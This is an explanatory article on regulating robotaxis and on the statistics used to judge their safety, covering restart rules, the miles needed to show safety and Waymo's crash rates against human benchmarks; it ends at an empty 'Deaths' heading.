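Texas will require robotaxi companies to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* notes that in late July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would make NHTSA set minimum safety standards for encounters with first responders. NHTSA was already developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

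Emergency crews may provide better evidence. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, are surveying firefighters, paramedics and police about working around driverless vehicles, according to FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026). A survey can reveal incidents that never led to a crash report, though people who have had trouble with a robotaxi may be more likely to respond.

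Morrison wants cars to get out of the way, while Koopman wants them to stay still after a possible injury. These demands conflict when a car has stopped among people on foot at an emergency scene. One answer is to let people at the scene move the car, since a firefighter standing beside it can check underneath better than a remote assistant can through its cameras. The constable in Dallas could move the Waymo car because it had a steering wheel. Zoox's robotaxi doesn't have one, so a rescuer would need another way to control it.

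### Who may restart a stopped car?

Once a car has reached its minimal risk condition, somebody or something has to decide when it can leave. Kröger and Brettin knew of no earlier work on this step from their perspective, since most studies of the fallback end when the car has stopped. The rules they compared, which cover fully automated cars in general, differ on how much the car may do by itself:

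| Rules | Who may restart the car | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The car itself, or an operator on board or at a distance | The car's checks or the operator must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone |
| ISO 23793-1 | Never the car alone | A person must interact with the system |
| Germany | A remote supervisor, together with the car | The supervisor approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggests another if the car requests one |
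| Switzerland | An operator, together with the car | The operator approves a proposed manoeuvre; if the car cannot carry one out, only a driver at the scene may move it |

Under the German arrangement, the person and the software check each other, because the automated driving system also has to accept the supervisor's suggestion. This could catch a careless instruction. The check is weaker when both rely on the same information, and a remote supervisor sees the scene mainly through the stranded car's own sensors. If a crash has damaged those sensors, the supervisor may have to approve a manoeuvre with a poor view of where the car would go.

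EU rules require cameras covering the cabin and the car's surroundings if a remote operator is part of the maker's safety concept. According to Kröger and Brettin, the operator has to understand what is happening inside and outside the car, make sure the cause of the stop is gone, plan a way back into traffic, and monitor the moving car before returning control to the system. The operator may be looking after several vehicles, and may have had nothing to do for hours before the request arrived. Kröger and Brettin therefore expect mistakes, though perhaps fewer as operators gain experience.

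Restarting may be the wrong choice even when the cause of the stop is gone. Suppose a car built for dry weather stops on a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain. When the rain ends, the car is back inside its operational design domain, but it has to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin think an operator could reasonably leave it on the shoulder. If the car had stopped in a live lane, they would give the check much higher priority, because every minute there is dangerous.

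Kröger and Brettin also warn that moving a defective car can make its position worse. A remote operator may lose the connection halfway to the shoulder, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Waiting is also risky, because a shoulder that was safe when the car stopped may become unsafe as traffic changes.

None of these rules would clearly have protected the woman in San Francisco, because they apply when a car leaves a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software treated the first halt as part of an unfinished manoeuvre, and a pause of a twentieth of a second hardly meets SAE's requirement for a stable stop. To cover such a case, a rule against moving after a collision would have to apply to any halt, even one made before the car had finished its manoeuvre.

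The EU's test also concerns the cause of the stop, not whether the space around and under the car is clear. Zoox's 2025 recall addressed a similar danger to a person lying beside the car. Kröger and Brettin suggest that improved systems could eventually check their own health and largely plan their own return to traffic, but consider outside help indispensable at first. A health check would need to cover more than the car's parts. Exponent found nothing wrong with the Cruise robotaxi's parts, so a check limited to them would have cleared it to drive on.

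## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

Cruise's robotaxis had covered more than five million miles by the time one of them dragged a pedestrian. In 2013, Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death, so a fleet of average human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without a death. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would be almost no evidence that a driverless car is as safe as an average human driver.

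### What a record without deaths can rule out

Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance *r* of a death, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck. The useful question is how dangerous it could be before that luck became implausible. If 5% is the limit of plausible luck, then e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *rn* ≈ 3 and

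*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After five million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 per five million miles, or 60 per 100 million. This is about 55 times the human rate, so the record would rule out only death rates higher than that.

Engineers would say they have 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. This means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this car's rate is below 3/*n*.

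If people do die, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of deaths. When the expected number is *m* = *rn*, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is e^(−*m*)*m*ᵏ/*k*!. The limit is then the value of *m* at which so few deaths would have only a 5% chance. Using the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives these distances:

| Deaths recorded | Highest expected number still plausible | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than the human one |
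|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

The company has to set the distance in advance. If it extends the test after every death until the figures look good enough, an unsafe car has more than a 5% chance of passing.

The same distribution also gives a lower limit. After 10 deaths, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the upper limit is almost four times the lower. After 100 deaths, it runs from 81 to 122. A precise estimate of a death rate therefore needs many deaths, which take a very long time to accumulate if the car is safe.

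### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

The best-known version of this calculation comes from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they match human drivers, to measure their death rate precisely, and to show that they are better. They repeated each calculation for injuries and for crashes of any kind, using human rates per 100 million miles:

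| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

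The figure of 275 million miles comes from setting 3/*n* equal to the number of deaths per mile in human-driven cars and solving for *n*, the number of miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would together take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the random variation in any count of random events. If a fleet records *x* deaths, the 95% interval is roughly *x* ± 1.96√*x*. For the margin of error to be 20% of the count, 1.96/√*x* must equal 0.2, so *x* is 96. At the death rate for human drivers, a fleet would record 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

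The 11 billion allow for two kinds of mistake. A test may pass a car that is no better than human drivers, or it may fail a car that really is better. Kalra and Paddock limit the chance of the former to 5% and of the latter to 20%. If *H* is the human rate and *r* the car's true rate, the distance is

*n* = *r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *r*))²

where 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 20%. Someone willing to miss a real 20% improvement half the time could drop the 0.842 and manage with 5 billion miles.

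Because the formula divides by the square of *H* − *r*, small improvements take far more miles to show than large ones. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. If the cars were 80% safer than human drivers, 578 million miles would probably be enough, which is about a twentieth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average and have only a 5% chance of causing two or fewer. The safer cars would cause 1.3 on average and have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer.

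This example uses the exact Poisson figures because the formula works badly with so few deaths. The formula would give 177 million miles, which can't be enough, since even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million. Kalra and Paddock say the approximation behind the formula is suitable for counts above about 30.

The distance also depends on what the public will accept. A weaker test would only require a car to be not much worse than human drivers. If the test allowed a rate up to 10% above the human one, and the car was truly 20% better, the formula would give about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

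Showing that a driverless car causes few injuries takes far fewer miles than showing that it causes few deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. But a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate. The ratio of injuries to deaths is fairly stable for human drivers, but it could be different for a driverless car. The car might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that distracted people have and still, very rarely, drive at full speed into something its software did not detect.

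The death rate for human driving also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and a driverless car could have been shown to meet that standard by driving 173 million miles without a death. The required distance grows as human-driven cars get safer. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rates as known exactly, although police records miss many injuries and crashes, so their distances are on the low side.

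### Why only a hundred cars?

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it may put large numbers of cars on the road, not whether cars already in large-scale use have turned out to be safe. He compared this to aviation, where accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be safe before it has carried any passengers.

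When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and 1.3 million miles. The insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, passed 200 million miles with no human driver in the car in February 2026. Driving 275 million miles is now practical for a large fleet, though 11 billion would still take many years at recent rates. But passengers and other road users carried the risk while Waymo accumulated its miles, and a new company has no such record.

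### Starting from a belief that the car is safe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. In practice, a company has other reasons to think its car is safe before the car goes on the road, such as its design and earlier test results. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) worked out how much those reasons could reduce the number of miles needed.

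Bayesian inference starts with a probability that the car is safe and updates it as the miles accumulate. The usual form needs a probability distribution over all possible death rates. Nobody has good grounds for specifying that much detail, and when there are few or no deaths to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the invented details. *Conservative* Bayesian inference needs only one belief from the assessor, such as being 90% sure that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. It then uses the distribution that makes the car look worst among all those that fit this belief.

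With a clean record, that worst case has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its target, or its rate is just above the human one, which is the unacceptable rate that driving is slowest to expose. Let *θ* be the prior belief that the car meets its target, and *p* the human death rate. Since the target is a hundredth of *p*, clean miles multiply the odds in the car's favour by e^(0.99*pn*). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance has to satisfy

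(*θ* / (1 − *θ*)) × e^(0.99*pn*) = 19

If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to slightly more than double, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to increase 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

| Prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
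|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts about 50% sure that the car is safe enough needs nearly the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Here, 95% is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no miles to reach that level, and one who starts 90% sure has most of the confidence before the first mile. Strigini, who worked on these papers, similarly says that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could have had before it.

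A company that relies on a strong belief to reduce the required miles also has much more to lose from one fatal crash. If one person dies, the same formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas in the simple Poisson calculation one death raises it from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is larger because a death changes the worst case. The worst case is now that a car meeting its target would be close to perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. The 1.6 billion figure depends on how close to perfect a car could be, and Zhao and colleagues set that limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

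### What could justify being 90% sure?

Zhao and colleagues cite a simple backup system as one ground for confidence in a driverless car's safety. Engineers can't prove that a large neural network is correct, but they may be able to verify a separate system that works without machine learning and only has to bring the car to a safe stop. If that backup prevents the accidents that the main software would cause, the car as a whole could be much safer than its main software. The backup's design therefore affects how many miles the company has to drive to show that the car is safe.

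*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, suggests how to put a number on the belief that a system has no safety faults. The assessor would take similar systems that engineers had proved free of such faults in a similar way, find out how many really were free of them after long use, and lower the figure to allow for poor data. Simulated driving without failures could raise the figure again.

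This is sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone could reach 90% this way today. Driverless cars are new, so few similar systems have been in service for long. The companies described earlier also publish no failure rates for their backups, so outsiders have little to start from.

Even a proof that the backup works as specified would not establish the death rate of the whole car. Suppose the main software alone would cause as many deaths as human drivers do. To make the car 100 times safer than human drivers, the backup has to prevent 99 of every 100 of those deaths. If it never starts in 5 of every 100 cases (an invented figure) because no problem is detected, the car can be at most 20 times safer, however well the backup stops it. Zoox's recall over inaccurately confident predictions shows how that could happen, since no part had failed.

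The chance that a backup succeeds also depends on the situations the main software gets the car into. Zhao and colleagues point out that these situations change as the main software changes, even if nobody touches the backup. They conclude that how to support a strong enough belief "remains an unsolved problem". The 69 million miles are therefore best read as the driving a company could avoid if it had such evidence. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has it yet.

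### When the software or the roads change

All of these distances assume that the death rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they estimated that demonstrating this would take at least 30 billion miles of testing. They argued that if a company then changed a single line of its planning software, it would have to start again, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new failure.

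The estimate of 30 billion miles is too low for 95% confidence. It is the average distance between deaths at the target rate, and the 3/*n* rule requires three times that distance. Restarting the count after every change would be too strict, because an engineer who corrects one parameter usually has some idea of what it affects, and a company that updates its software every month would never have more than a month of miles to count. But treating every mile since the first prototype as equally relevant is worse, because a single bad update could make the car much more dangerous while the earlier miles still counted as evidence that it was safe.

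Zhao and colleagues give a possible defence of assuming a constant accident rate. If a simple backup prevents most accidents, the rate for the whole car might stay roughly constant while the main software changes. They call this only a first approximation, and it again depends on the backup working as well as its makers hope.

The roads and weather a fleet drives in matter as much as its software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, 95% of them on city streets and 5% on motorways. Over the whole distance, it has matched the human rate. But it has driven only 13.75 million miles on motorways, for which the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 22 deaths per 100 million miles, about 20 times the overall human rate. If the company then moves most of its cars onto motorways, the overall figure no longer applies to its driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a company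 could collect easy miles on empty roads. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) presents a method that assumes testing is spread evenly over the operational design domain, and warns that uneven testing can lead to wrong conclusions.

There is direct evidence that the rate differs between places. Jang compared crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA with estimates of its mileage, and found 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix, about 7 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10.2 in Austin. These rates include reported crashes of every severity, whoever caused them. If all four cities had shared the average rate of 5.6, Phoenix would have had about 261 crashes instead of 134, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Some of the difference may come from the mileage estimates, because Jang divided the mileage among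 the cities by their shares of all the miles driven since service began. This method understates recent driving in a city where the service has grown fast, and so overstates its crash rate.

Crashes are also not fully independent. One cause can affect many cars on the same day, as the San Francisco blackout did. According to Morton and colleagues, accident counts often vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. When they do, the intervals given earlier are too narrow, and a fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary conditions without a death before a single event caused several in one evening.

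The records may lack the detail that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either let the car carry out its plan or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records failures but not their type, the assessor has to assume what proportion were of each type. They found that even an assumption meant to be cautious can make the software look safer than it is.

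### How much is an old mile worth?

An assessor can give old miles less weight instead of counting them in full or discarding them. In the method of Morton and colleagues, the assessor starts from the old event rate and states, as a variance, how far the new rate might differ from it. Dividing the old rate by the variance gives the number of miles the old record counts as. If the old rate was 0.5 events per million miles and the variance is 0.1, the record counts as 5 million miles with 2.5 events, even if the cars drove 100 million. With a variance of 0.5, it counts as only 1 million miles.

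This makes the discount explicit, but someone still has to choose the variance. Old evidence can also increase the distance needed. Morton and colleagues found that this always happened when the old rate was worse than the permitted one and the required confidence was at least 95%. It could also happen when the old rate was slightly better than the permitted one, if the assessor trusted the old record only moderately.

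Zhao and colleagues ask instead how sure the assessor is that the new software, or the new city, is no worse than the old. They take a car with 69 million clean miles and the 90% belief described earlier, and calculate how many more clean miles it needs after the change:

| Belief that the change made the car no less safe | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

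With a doubt of 1%, the car needs 19 million miles. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more miles than it did in the first place, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the 90% belief applied only to the old version, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. If the design evidence applies equally to the new version, it would be better to use that evidence directly and start again.

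In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through a city's winter and is now driving in its summer with the same software. They count driving scenarios instead of miles and assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 summer scenarios, the confidence that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, as would about 120 more summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the doubt about whether winter experience applies to summer.

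The inputs are illustrative, and the change is a convenient one, from harder conditions to easier ones. Robotaxi companies mostly expand the other way, from dry streets to snow or from city speeds to motorways. An assessor then has little reason to believe that the new conditions are at least as easy as the old ones, so the old miles provide little evidence that the car is safe in them.

Insurers have long had a similar problem with customers who have short records, and Jang applies their solution, called credibility weighting, to cities. The estimate for each city is a mixture of its own crash rate and the average for all of them:

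estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

The weight *Z* given to a city's own record grows with the distance driven there. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, has a weight of 0.46, so its own rate of 2.9 becomes an estimate of 4.4. Austin, with 7 million miles, has a weight of only 0.12, so its own rate of 10.2 becomes an estimate of 6.1. By these figures, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

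To predict the crash rate in a city with no driverless record, Jang gives the most weight to cities with similar streets, population and past crashes. With only four cities to test it on, this method did no better than treating them all as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that about twelve cities would be needed to show a benefit. The predictions are very imprecise, with a 95% interval for Miami of 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

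The middle estimates also look doubtful. For Miami, Boston and Denver they lie between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rate in any of the four cities with real data. The calculation seems to leave out the effect of the software version, which in the same model raises the crash rate of Waymo's main release about sixfold. Even that effect may not be real, because Jang's sources give mileage by city, not by release, and the main release may have driven most of the miles.

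## What does the crash record show so far?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough about its mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, which it calls "rider-only" miles. That is close to the 275 million miles required in Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation. The cars drove in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

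### How firm are the percentages?

For each kind of crash, Waymo reports a percentage reduction and a difference in the number of crashes, which together are enough to calculate the counts. Its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94.82%. That means human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had 3.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
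|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution and treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they account only for random variation in Waymo's counts. Multiplying each area's published crash rate by its miles gives the same totals for airbag and injury crashes, so the figures are at least consistent.

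The serious-injury result is the easiest to change because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report classifies it that way, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. If a hypothetical five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would be 8 and the reduction would be 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%.

The Machine Record lists several crashes since June that may be added to the three. In July, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and ran into a Waymo (*A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In September, a speeding SUV in Los Angeles crossed the road and hit a Waymo head-on (*A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped. In November, a driver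 in Phoenix ran into a Waymo stopped at a junction, and one person had life-threatening injuries (*A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*).

A human driver ran into the Waymo in all four cases, but the crashes could still count because the comparison ignores fault. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring, and at that pace it would have driven another 77 million by mid-November. If the police reports confirm that all four injuries were serious and there were no other cases, the total would be 7 against about 75 expected, or 91% fewer. At the earlier rate of three crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo would have had about one in the next 77 million, not four. But the earlier three are those left after Waymo checked the police reports, and these four have not been checked this way.

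The percentages have changed little between releases. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in crashes causing any injury was 82% both times. But each release includes all the earlier miles, so a recent rise in crash rates would take a while to show.

### Where do the expected crashes come from?

Waymo's researchers had to make several choices to estimate the 58 and the 1,024. They start with police-recorded crashes and the miles people drove in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because the comparison is for surface streets.

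The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one per 100. Waymo's rate is also per crashed vehicle, because its data include every Waymo that crashes and only the miles Waymos drive. In this example, comparing Waymo's rate with the human rate per crash would make Waymo look twice as bad as it is. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

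Federal researchers estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers by about 47% to compensate. It doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

Crash rates also vary within a city. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often per mile, so its researchers weight the human crash rate towards the places where its cars drive most.

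Finally, the figures for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes regardless of who caused them. This prevents Waymo from leaving out crashes it blames on others, but it also means that its rate includes crashes no driver could have avoided. A crash counts toward Waymo's rate only if something touches the Waymo. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide only with each other, neither Waymo's figures nor the human benchmark would count the Waymo as involved in a crash.

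An outside study makes it possible to check the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, built its own benchmark for Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. It used police-recorded crashes from 2021 to 2024, without freeways, without a correction for under-reporting and without any weighting towards busy districts. The two sets of human injury-crash rates, per million miles, compare as follows:

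| Area | Waymo's benchmark | The same without its under-reporting correction | IIHS's human rate | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Without the correction, the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. Much of that gap probably comes from geography, because IIHS averages over the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense parts. Weighting for where the cars drive is right in principle, but it has a very large effect in San Francisco, which contributes more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes.

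A harsh test is to drop both adjustments and apply IIHS's human rates to Waymo's miles. In the four cities that both cover, human drivers would then have had about 373 injury crashes. Waymo had 176, or 53% fewer. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes injuries that no police officer recorded. The 82% figure depends a good deal on the benchmark, but Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes under either one. The serious-injury result depends less on the benchmark. Even if Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for those crashes were also 3.6 times too high, human drivers would have had about 34, against Waymo's 3.

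### Which crashes became rarer?

Waymo bases its comparison on peer-reviewed work by its own researchers. The largest study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million rider-only miles to January 2025 and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's cars also had fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The researchers found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

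The pattern was similar at 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected, and that difference accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. One of the seven is presumably the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the child reported minor injuries, and the investigation is still open.

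Rear-end crashes fell much less, from 169 expected to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes compared with 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes compared with 30 expected, but neither difference is statistically significant. A driverless car has less control over whether other vehicles hit it than over whether it hits them.

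Teoh and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, but there were so few cases that the true rates could be about the same.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so he needed no mileage data and could include every operator. He used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order. A language model sorted the written accounts into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. He then compared the two sets of crashes for 2021 to 2024 under several definitions of a crash serious enough to report to the police, and kept only the differences that appeared under all of them.

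Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes involving human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, and for single-vehicle crashes it was 19% to 56%. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the model that classified the crashes tended to put too many in that category, so correcting its errors would widen the difference. The federal data have no field for checking how the model classified turning crashes.

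In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. In human traffic the ratio is one to one. The result was similar when Waymo, the dominant operator, was excluded, but the uncertainty interval then ran from zero to almost one in two. A smaller share of one crash type also does not mean a lower rate, since single-vehicle crashes could make up a smaller share of a company's crashes only because it has far more crashes of other types.

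### What do insurance claims add?

Police and company reports contain little information about who was responsible. Liability claims are a better indication, because people make them when they believe the other side should pay. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas.

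According to Jang's summary of the results, Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer. This implies that human drivers would have been expected to have about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

This study does not depend on Waymo's reports to NHTSA or on guesses about what people tell the police, but it still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and, like much of the other research, on Waymo's cooperation. Claims are also an imperfect measure of responsibility, since people can file them without good grounds or not file them at all.

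### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's staff wrote most of the research, and the company benefits from favorable results. But Noah Goodall, an outside researcher, told Understanding AI that Waymo had "been the best of the companies doing this" (*Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*). Waymo also lets anyone download the crash list, mileage and benchmarks behind its figures.

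The IIHS study is the best answer to this objection. Its researchers read the account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

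But the operators write those accounts. When Jang checked them against the other fields in the federal data, 18% of the accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment didn't mention the airbag. His language model's output also tended to follow the operator's framing. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle.

Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting every recorded airbag deployment as reportable. They also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes were counted as reportable, its total would rise from 64 to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

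Streetsblog USA (2026) also criticizes the average driver as far too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on the roads as they are. It would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues note that it is legitimate to ask how the cars compare with average drivers and with sober ones, but that a lower crash rate than people have does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

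Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. To account for this, the insurance study compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions shrank only from 88% to 86% for property damage claims and from 92% to 90% for injury claims, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Road selection is harder to rule out. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human drivers'. The limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes on slow roads hurt people less, so part of Waymo's advantage in injuries may come from driving on them. Waymo's weighting by district should remove some of this effect,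 but it does not account for speed limits. It also does not account for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse, because a larger share of its crashes happened in the dark and people crash more often late at night.

Another part of the advantage comes from driverless cars often being empty. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver who can get hurt. Across all operators, Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of the more severe human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap.

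Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars have fewer hard collisions. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel it by adding empty cars to traffic.

Before June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of damage. Now they can leave out a crash that caused no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, unless only one vehicle was involved or their own car struck something. Waymo (2025) concluded that no human benchmark matched the new rule and stopped comparing minor crashes. The change should not affect the results for injuries and airbag deployments, since companies must still report all of those. But it will lower the total number of reported crashes even if driving is no safer.

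Even before the change, raw totals were misleading. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because a company may tow a driverless car for a scratched sensor when a person would have driven the car home. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was.

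### Deaths

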